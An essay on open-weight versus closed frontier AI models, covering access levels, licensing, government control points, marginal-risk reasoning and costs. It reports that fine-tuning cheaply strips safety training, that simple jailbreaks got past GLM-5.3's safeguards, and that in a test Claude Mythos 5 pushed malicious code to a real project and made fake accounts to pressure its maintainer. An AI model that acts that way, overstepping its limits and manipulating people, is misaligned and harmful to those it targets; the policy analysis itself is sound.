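# Open or closed frontier AI: licensing, limits on production, and the trade-off between access and risk

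## Open weights, closed models and the kinds of control

Frontier AI models are among the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They write software, answer scientific questions and work through long computer tasks with little supervision. Some companies publish their finished models for anyone to download. Others keep them on their own servers and either sell access or let nobody outside the company use them. Governments have started to restrict who may build or release such models. The debate over open and closed AI is about who should have access to the most capable models, on what conditions, and who should decide.

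### What a downloaded copy allows

Much of the debate concerns a model's weights. A developer trains a model on very large amounts of data, adjusting the numbers inside it little by little to improve its outputs. The weights are the final values of those numbers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a set of files. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July 2026. The *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters, and the newsletter Interconnected gave the download size as 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one consumer hard drive.

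People who use a closed model don't have access to its weights. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through an API (a channel by which one program calls another), and the developer's servers run the model and return the answer. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and can then use the model without the developer.

The most ordinary use of that independence is privacy. Users of a hosted model must send their questions and documents to another company, whereas an open-weight model can run entirely on machines its user controls. The law firm Cooley, in *Unlocking the Weights*, calls this a meaningful benefit for organisations with trade secrets or regulated data. Those organisations must also do the work a host would have done, including security and filtering bad outputs. The largest models need powerful hardware too. The technology site Notebookcheck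 suggested loading Kimi K3 in full on a server such as Nvidia's DGX B200, which has 1,440 gigabytes of memory on its graphics chips. Most people who want to use a model of that size will rent machines or go to a company that hosts it.

Anyone with a copy can also fine-tune it, which means changing its weights with a short extra round of training on new examples. Bengio and colleagues mention adaptations for minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes, all far cheaper than building a model from scratch.

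The same technique removes safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Filters and monitoring usually run on the developer's servers, so anyone running a private copy can leave them out. The training that teaches a model to refuse is stored in the weights, but further training can undo it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites one group of researchers that stripped the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing, and another that needed only about a hundred examples. Researchers have done something similar to closed models through a developer's own fine-tuning service, but there the developer can notice and cut the customer off. Bengio and colleagues report that keeping dangerous material out of the training data can resist harmful fine-tuning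 ten times better than defences added later, though the model may also lose some useful knowledge.

Finally, a downloaded copy is permanent. The developer of a hosted model can repair it, limit it or switch it off for everyone, but nobody can do that to files on other people's disks. Websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take one down, and Bengio and colleagues think this hinders casual wrongdoers, but determined ones will find a copy that somebody has saved or posted elsewhere. Permanence appeals to honest users because no company can withdraw or alter a model their work depends on. Keeping a model closed also depends on its developer's security, since theft of the weights would have the same effect as publication. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres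 could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

### The ladder of access

Between a secret model and a fully public one lie several intermediate arrangements. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access after studying how developers had released their systems from 2018 to 2022, and Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale with seven. With the models of late 2026 filled in, the main rungs are these:

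- Internal use only. The developer's own staff can run the model and nobody else can. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, described such models at two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic.
- Selected partners. The developer picks the outsiders who may use the model on a server. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 to security teams in the US public sector once it has verified them, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).
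- A public hosted service. Any customer can send requests, within limits that the developer sets. Claude Opus 5.5 is an example.
- A hosted service with fine-tuning. Customers can adapt the model with their own examples, but the adapted weights stay on the developer's servers. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 as their example, a model that OpenAI has since followed with newer ones.
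- Open weights. Anyone may download the model and run it. Moonshot AI put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, on Hugging Face in early November 2026, as reported in TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).
- Full open source. The developer also publishes the code and enough about the training data for others to rebuild the model. The OSPO Alliance (2025), a network that promotes open-source software in organisations, lists the OLMo models among its examples. Nothing on that list is a frontier model.

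A developer can offer the same model with different levels of access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models, including Opus 5.5, block most cybersecurity work, because a skill that helps a defender find a flaw also helps an attacker exploit it. Security professionals who pass a check can use Opus 5.5 with fewer blocks.

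Developers also move models along the ladder through staged releases, widening access step by step and looking for problems in between. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months. Anthropic first limited its Mythos model to chosen organisations because of its skill at finding software flaws, and in June 2026 opened a version to the public with added safeguards, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). Moonshot AI set a faster schedule, putting K3.1 Pro on its own servers on 23 October and promising the weights by 4 November. Such plans can fail. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI meant to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days.

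Some steps toward openness are harder to reverse than others. A developer can close a hosted service the same afternoon it opens. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical boundary at the public release of the weights, because after that the developer can no longer update a filter, watch for misuse or revoke anyone's access. Correcting a mistake made before that release takes time and money, but no remedy afterward can reach every copy, which is why so much of the policy argument concerns this step.

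### Two confusions of vocabulary

The Open Source Initiative, which sets standards for open-source software, defines an AI system as open source only if people are free to use, study, modify and share it for any purpose without asking permission. To make those freedoms practical, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot lawfully share if they describe it fully. Journalists and companies often use the term more loosely, for any model that can be downloaded.

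Few well-known models are fully open. Meta's Llama models come with restrictive terms and without their training code. BLOOM, from an international research group called BigScience, comes closer. Its weights, data and code are all available, but with restrictions on use, and Bengio and colleagues put it in a separate category just short of fully open. With the weights alone, a researcher can test and change a model but cannot reproduce it or check what went into it. The missing data and code matter much less for misuse, because the weights are enough to run a model and remove its safeguards. The distinction between open weights and open source also has some legal effect. Cooley notes that the European Union's AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from certain documentation duties, though they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training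 content.

The word "licence" causes even more confusion. The "Kimi K3 License" lets anyone run, modify and resell Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model free of charge, with exceptions for large businesses. A company that sells access to models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users must display the model's name. These are terms of use, a private agreement between the owner of a work and the people who copy it. If someone breaks them, the owner has to find out and go to court.

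A government licence is permission that the law requires before an act and that officials can refuse or withdraw. Registration is milder because the developer must tell the government what it is doing but need not wait for approval. Terms of use can forbid dangerous conduct, but they are a weak substitute for either. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite allegations that Chinese users applied Llama models to military purposes although Meta's terms prohibited it. They conclude that what people can technically do with the weights matters more than what the terms permit.

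### Where a government can act

A government that wants to control AI can step in at four points between the chip factory and the user.

- Inputs: it can restrict the sale or export of the advanced chips on which developers train and run models.
- The training run: it can attach duties, or a requirement of permission, to any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computing.
- The release: it can demand tests or a licence before a developer offers a model to customers or publishes the weights.
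- The use: it can forbid particular applications, or place duties on the businesses that deploy a model, whoever made it.

Controls on training runs usually rely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. In the United States, a 2023 order by President Biden set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Regulators like the measure because a developer knows the number before training starts. Toh and Jain call it coarse because better methods keep producing more capable models with the same compute, so a fixed threshold no longer corresponds to the level of capability it was meant to catch.

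Where to apply controls depends on how open the model is. If one company hosts the model, a government can order it to stop a harmful use, and the company can see its customers and cut them off. Once the weights are public, the government has to enforce the same rule against everyone with a copy, including people abroad. The release is the last point at which a single decision can cover all of them. Chip controls still have some effect after release, because a model as large as Kimi K3 is useless without the hardware to run it, but they weaken as people find ways to do the same work on smaller machines.

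All the controls mentioned so far can apply before anyone is harmed. The main alternative is liability, which lets developers and users act without permission but has courts make whoever is responsible pay for any damage afterwards. Liability doesn't restrict harmless projects or require officials to predict which models are dangerous. That prediction is hard. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

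But liability needs a defendant the victim can identify and who can pay, and open weights make such a defendant harder to find. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 disclaim all liability for what the model does. Cooley warns that companies running such models themselves may have no developer to share the cost of a harmful output. Bengio and colleagues find it unclear who should be held responsible if a stranger retrains the model and a third person misuses the result. The threat of a lawsuit also does little to deter someone who intends a crime, and no payment can make up for a catastrophe. Liability therefore suits accidents of ordinary size better than the extreme misuse that worries advocates of licensing, and a government can use it alongside rules that apply before harm occurs.

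Two developments made these choices urgent in 2026. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it above all but one of the leading closed models. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had ranked so high before. The US government had already begun to restrict American closed models. Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that Anthropic restored some organisations' access to Mythos in June only after the US government gave permission.

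## The argument for keeping dangerous models closed

The case against publishing weights concerns only some models. Few people object to an open model that translates letters or summarises court filings. They worry about models that could help someone start an epidemic or shut down computer systems that a whole country depends on. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Some models give real help to people who want to cause harm on a very large scale.
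2. Anyone who has the weights can get around the safeguards.
3. Nobody can undo a release.
4. The release adds to the harm that people could already do with other models and tools.
5. Defenders do not gain as much from the release as attackers do.

If all five premises are true of a model, its weights should stay with the developer. The premises about safeguards and recall apply to open weights in general. The other three depend on the model and the date, so the argument can hold for one release but not for another from the same month.

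### Whether models help with large-scale harm

The clearest evidence comes from hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and measures how far models get in attacking them. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path built in for models to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on computer security, reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts.

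The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. For GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never got in. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. No security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had also switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so the results in its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) do not describe the version the public can use. That is some reassurance about the public version, but it matters much less to the argument about releasing weights,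 because a criminal with a private copy would also run it without the safeguards.

The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware and found limits to what it could do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the top class, "Elite". OpenAI nonetheless rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI defines a "Critical" model as one that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a goal.

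To cause harm on a very large scale, an attacker would have to break into a target such as a power grid or a hospital system, or into a great many ordinary companies' networks at once. The low cost of each attempt makes the second route easier to imagine. A thousand attempts at the median cost would come to $168,000, although real networks have defenders and many attempts would fail.

In biology the possible harm is greater and the evidence is less direct. AISI reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models now outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed. Zhang notes that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.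 Anthropic added that ruling out the next level of danger might soon be difficult or impossible with current methods.

These are tests of knowledge and advice. A person who wants to make a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and a high score on a troubleshooting test does not measure how far a novice would get in a real laboratory. The first premise is therefore well supported for attacks on poorly defended networks, but for biology it rests on the fact that nobody has ruled out the danger. Whether that is enough depends on who should bear the burden of proof, which is the source of much of the disagreement about open models. Supporters of openness generally want evidence of harm before they accept a restriction, while their opponents answer that in the case of an epidemic the evidence would come too late.

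### Whether safeguards survive publication

Earlier experiments showed that a little fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can at most make the process onerous. Thousands of open text models altered to disable their safeguards are already in circulation.

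Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, a team led by Eric Wallace trained it to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, as a determined and well-funded wrongdoer might, and then tested the result. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b, the larger version, scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models on that test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of a human expert's score. But DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability of open models without substantially advancing it, and OpenAI released the model.

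The test was a sensible response to the second premise, because if the safeguards will fail, a developer ought to find out how dangerous the model is without them. But the test did not make the model safer, and the reassuring result depended on what other companies had already released.

A second line of work filters dangerous material out of the training data, which can make a model far more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than defences added later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of several small models, and the models did no worse on unrelated subjects. Casper and colleagues add that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone supplied to it, for example through a search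 tool.

Later results are mixed. In the review by Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to last when it removes a whole field of science, but does not last when it targets a narrow topic or a model's manners and willingness to refuse. Wallace's team tried a form of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Hacking may be the hardest case, because a model learns to attack software from much the same material it uses to learn to write and defend it. A developer might therefore be able to publish a strong model that knows little about dangerous viruses, but it is much harder to see how to publish one that programs very well and cannot hack.

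A more basic problem, according to tests of open models released in 2026, is that many had weak safeguards from the first day. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that testers were "largely unimpeded by safeguards" when they examined two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2 would help build tools for breaking into systems and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, although it seemed to resist manipulation better than other Chinese open models. AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together, and The Decoder reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive hacking work either.

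GLM-5.3 followed in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so they have an interest in the comparison, but the government tests of other open models support their findings.

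None of these tests required anyone to retrain the model. Better safeguards at release would have stopped some casual misuse, and developers of open models could add them, but those safeguards would not stop someone willing to retrain the model.

Safeguards on hosted models also fail sometimes. OpenAI reports that in its own test of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Astra failed to refuse about one attempt in twelve. But the developer of a hosted model can still respond to misuse. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk and monitors them more closely.

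### A release with no recall

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up control over which version people use. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face. If testers found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone use it.

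*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a developer planning to publish weights should treat a model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than the developer of a hosted model would. This view has some credibility because Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, helped write the framework.

Tse and colleagues also raise the best objection to this premise. They expect the risk of misuse at the frontier to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because the largest open models are hard to run and alter. That rules out many petty criminals, but rented hardware lowers the barrier. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with about $85 with the closed Claude models used for comparison. The barrier also falls with time. Epoch AI's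 *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a home graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

Developers can make better use of the period before release. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This lets defenders use the model to look for flaws in their own systems before attackers have it. But Z.ai's limited release didn't produce safeguards that held up, as Anthropic's tests in September showed.

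The permanence of release is the least disputed of the five premises. The industry letter in favour of open weights, described below, concedes it. On its own it proves little, since releasing a harmless model is just as permanent.

### Harm beyond what already exists

A model can be dangerous, unprotected and impossible to recall, and its release may still make no difference, if people could do the same harm without it. Marginal risk is the harm we should expect if the developer releases the model, minus the harm we should expect if it doesn't:

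marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for estimating it:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists already without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with closed models and with older tools such as search engines.
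5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to whatever is new.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They found that most studies at the time had skipped some of these steps, and that the evidence was too thin to establish the marginal risk of open models. The criticism was fair, because many of the people who gave early warnings showed that a chatbot could produce alarming text but didn't check whether the same text was already on the web.

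*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, working by itself, produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A malicious website could use such an attack to steal passwords and files from visitors whose copies of Firefox had not yet received the latest security fix. Skilled people have long been able to work out a flaw from its published fix, but here a model did so without their help. The main defence is to get fixes to users quickly, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could adapt by shortening the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. It is unclear how many criminals would carry out such attacks in practice, and how many of them could have got the same help from a closed model.

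That last question depends on the gap between open and closed models. If open models are far behind, anyone who wants the highest capability has to get it from a company and get past its filters. AISI and the research group Epoch AI have measured the gap by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between them. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch's most recent figure for hacking.

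| Measured by | Date | Ability compared | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The figures come from different tests, so small differences between rows don't mean much. In AISI's July results, the gap was shorter on narrow technical tasks than on long attacks that need planning. AISI's testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, which would tend to exaggerate the gap slightly. When closed models are improving quickly, a gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 led the open models on hacking but was well behind the best American models.

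The risk from open models can rise even if the gap between them and closed models stays the same. In December 2026, AISI judged that the gap had "broadly held" (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026), but open models had still improved. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open model to do about as well as Mythos 5, a leading closed model from June, on three new ranges with stronger defences than the old ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. If the pattern continues, a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra will be free to download around the middle of 2027. AISI treats the months in between as time for defenders to prepare.

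The size of the marginal risk depends heavily on what the model is compared with. GLM-5.3 was a moderate improvement over GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. Compared with closed models that had working filters, it added a good deal for people whom those filters would have stopped. If another developer was going to publish an equal model three months later, GLM-5.3 mostly made the same capabilities available three months sooner. Zhang says that evaluators often struggle to agree on this baseline, so two careful people can reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

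The usual choice is to compare a new model with what is already available, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. It is reasonable for a single decision, but it goes wrong over a series of them. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack in a given year is 1%, and that ten developers then publish one model each, every one of which adds 0.2 percentage points. The first release takes the chance from 1.0% to 1.2%, the second from 1.2% to 1.4%, and so on. Each looks negligible next to the one before. After the tenth the chance is 3%:

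10 × 0.2 percentage points = 2 percentage points

If the attack would kill a million people, expected deaths per year have risen from 10,000 to 30,000. Developers and officials decided ten times that another 2,000 expected deaths per year was too small an increase to worry about, but none of them ever decided that the full increase of 20,000 was acceptable.

One remedy is to compare the risk after every release with the risk at a fixed date before the first one. The tenth developer could fairly object that nine other companies caused most of the increase and that refusing its model would remove only a tenth of it. A better remedy is a limit on the total increase, agreed in advance, but no single company can impose one on its rivals. The example also assumes that every model adds something new. Ten near-copies of one model would add much less than ten times the risk of the first, and some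 of what a later release appears to add may already be available to anyone willing to work a little harder with an earlier one.

The fourth premise is hard to establish for most releases, but easier for the rare one that makes a new level of ability openly available. Defending every release by citing the previous one is still a mistake, even if each step of the reasoning is correct.

### Attackers and defenders

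In July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, signed Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect attacks, rehearse them and respond. They also argued that open models let many separate teams look for flaws and repair them, as with open-source software, where publishing the code has often improved security because more people could check it.

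Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered within days in a company statement. He agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, and said Anthropic had never asked for a ban on them. But he did not accept that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while the defence would take years even if everything went well. He compared the effort required to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into production. He wanted developers to test for this before release instead of assuming an answer.

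Both sides have money at stake. Several signatories sell the chips and computing services on which open models run, and Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones. But Amodei's example exposes a weakness in the letter's precedent. A programmer can write a software fix in an afternoon and send it to a billion devices at almost no cost, whereas a vaccine has to be tested and manufactured, and then people have to agree to take it. Experience with open-source software is therefore a poor guide to a threat like a pandemic. If a model could help someone cause one, giving the same model to every hospital would not offset the danger.

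For hacking, the question is more open. Defenders have gained a lot from AI. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in early November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. He said the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received more than a thousand security fixes in one month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks on such flaws.

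Yet defenders have to install a fix on every machine, and the Firefox experiment showed how an attacker can take advantage of the delay. An attacker also needs only one way in, as Zhang observes, and doesn't much mind if a tool fails nine times out of ten. A hospital or a bank cannot hand its systems over to an AI that makes occasional mistakes. In September, Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, similarly argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

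By late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to its notice on attackers using AI agents, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reported the agency's explanation that attackers were taking software security professionals had written to test their clients' defences and running it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resulting attacks were faster and more persistent than those of human hackers, and they cost little to repeat.

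The same notice also contains much that supports the case for open models. None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited was new, and the tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker could not already get. The attacks were noisy, so they were easy to detect, at least for now. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Jason Baker, a security consultant, had said much the same in the summer in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Criminals on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily GLM-5.2 would help them, but much of the AI-made malware that researchers had found was poor.

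Open models have made common crimes easier to commit, but there is no sign yet that they have caused a disaster. The notice also suggests that the contrast between open and closed models is not simple, because the resellers it mentions sold illegal access to models that attackers could use over the internet without having the weights.

Defenders can also get powerful models without a public release. Anthropic gave its restricted Mythos model to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, prefers open access. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke in that summer, and he says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the AI safety organisation SaferAI called this overstated. Papadatos said in The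 Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do.

Current evidence strongly supports the fifth premise for biology but doesn't settle it for hacking. Much depends on how quickly defenders can act on a model's findings, so a few months of restricted access may help them more than years of equal access. Having the weights could greatly help a security company with skilled staff but would do little for a small business with no security staff.

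### What closure does not protect against

Critics of the open letter should also accept its point that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Stolen weights could do as much damage as published ones, and AI companies might not be able to stop the best-equipped attackers. Customers can misuse a closed model too, as with the NCSC's resellers and the one attempt in twelve that got past Astra's refusals.

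The risk of theft reduces the benefit of keeping a model closed but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose publishing a model would add 2 percentage points to the yearly risk of catastrophe, and there is a one-in-four chance that somebody steals and distributes the weights. Keeping the model closed then avoids 1.5 points of risk instead of 2. The true figure could be higher or lower. A government that steals a model will probably keep it to itself, which prevents wide misuse, but that government may itself be very dangerous. Amodei thinks the most dangerous model of all may be one that an authoritarian state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

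A closed model can be dangerous even if nobody steals it and no customer misuses it. During the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems while their developers or outside evaluators were testing their hacking skills, Martin reported in September. Most of them got in by basic means, such as exposed passwords. One incident happened at AISI, in an exercise with seven models and 122 runs. AISI had left the internet connection on and the developers' filters off to see what the models could do. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, whose weights were private throughout, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

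In November 2026 Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

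The five premises concern what outsiders might do with a copy of the model. Where they hold, they are a good reason to withhold the weights, but they do not show that the developer can safely run the model or should have built it. Tse and colleagues excluded loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators and they cannot stop it, from their framework for open models because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. If they are right, closing a model does little to reduce that danger. The developer needs other protections, such as secure computers, outside testing and limits on what the model may do inside the company. For a model that its own makers cannot control, the most important decision is whether to build it, and that comes before any decision about publishing.

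## What is lost when models are kept closed

A developer that keeps a model's weights private keeps them from hospitals and universities as well as from criminals. The forgone benefit of a control is the value people would have had from a model, or from a freer form of access to it, and do not get because of the control:

forgone benefit = value with freer access − value with the access people actually have

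### Three kinds of loss

People often confuse three losses:

- Absence: nobody outside the developer can use the model at all.
- Delay: people get the model later than they could have, as patients do when a regulator is slow to approve a useful drug.
- Dependence: people can use the model straight away, but only through someone else's server and on that company's conditions.

Suppose a model would be worth $12 billion a year to its users if they could download it, and $9 billion a year if they could only use it through the developer's servers. If the developer shares it with nobody, users lose $12 billion a year. If the developer waits six months and then publishes the weights, users lose $6 billion once. If it offers a hosted service from the first day but never publishes the weights, users lose $3 billion a year. If it offers a hosted service from the first day and publishes the weights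 six months later, users lose $1.5 billion in total.

A ban on publishing weights would take away what people could do only with their own copy of a model, or could do more cheaply with one. They could still produce research and software with hosted models, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to use the first of these figures when arguing against the third policy.

If an equally good open model is already available, the public loses little when a developer withholds another, just as releasing it would add little marginal risk. Someone who defends a release by saying that it adds no danger beyond that of models people can already download should usually expect it to add little benefit too. The exception is a model that improves on existing ones only in harmless ways, such as by translating a neglected language better.

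### Cost

Higher cost is the easiest loss to measure. Customers of a closed model depend on its developer and the developer's chosen partners, because only they can sell access to it. Anyone with the hardware can host an open model and compete on price. In late 2025, customers could get OpenAI's GPT-5 only from OpenAI and Microsoft, but 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, compared the prices of open and closed models using data from OpenRouter, a service that software developers use to send requests to many companies' models. From May to September 2025, the average price of closed models, weighted by use, was about six times that of open ones. The open models scored about 90% as high as the closed ones on a test of PhD-level science questions. Even so, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens, the units of text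 that companies charge for, and received more than 95% of the revenue.

Nagle and Yue then estimated how much customers could save by switching to open models. They looked for cases where someone used a closed model although an open one was both cheaper and better on the benchmarks, and calculated what the open model would have cost. On OpenRouter, the savings came to between $104 million and $146 million for 2025. Because OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market, Nagle and Yue scaled the result up using three estimates of the market's total size, which gave a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion a year. Their preferred estimate is $24.8 billion, or about 70% of customers' spending, assuming a market of $35.1 billion.

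The $24.8 billion is what customers could have saved in 2025 by switching from closed to open models but did not, so a ban on open models would not have immediately cost them that amount. A better estimate of the immediate cost is the added expense of moving people who were using open models to closed ones, which Nagle and Yue put at $350 million to $1.23 billion a year. A ban would also have prevented customers from making the larger saving later.

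That chance seems to have been valuable, because many more people now use open models. In a 2026 snapshot of OpenRouter, the investor Tunguz found that open-weight models handled 69.1% of the tokens among models he could classify as open or closed. If open models still cost a sixth as much as closed ones, they would account for only about 27% of the spending. Use also jumps after each launch as developers try the new model, so a single snapshot may exaggerate the change.

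The price gap does not seem to have closed. In *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, Dubach wrote that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 cost about 88% less per token than Claude Opus 4.5. He also cited Z.ai's own claim that GLM-5 gave 95% of the performance of closed models at 15% of the cost. A ban would therefore probably cost users more now than in 2025.

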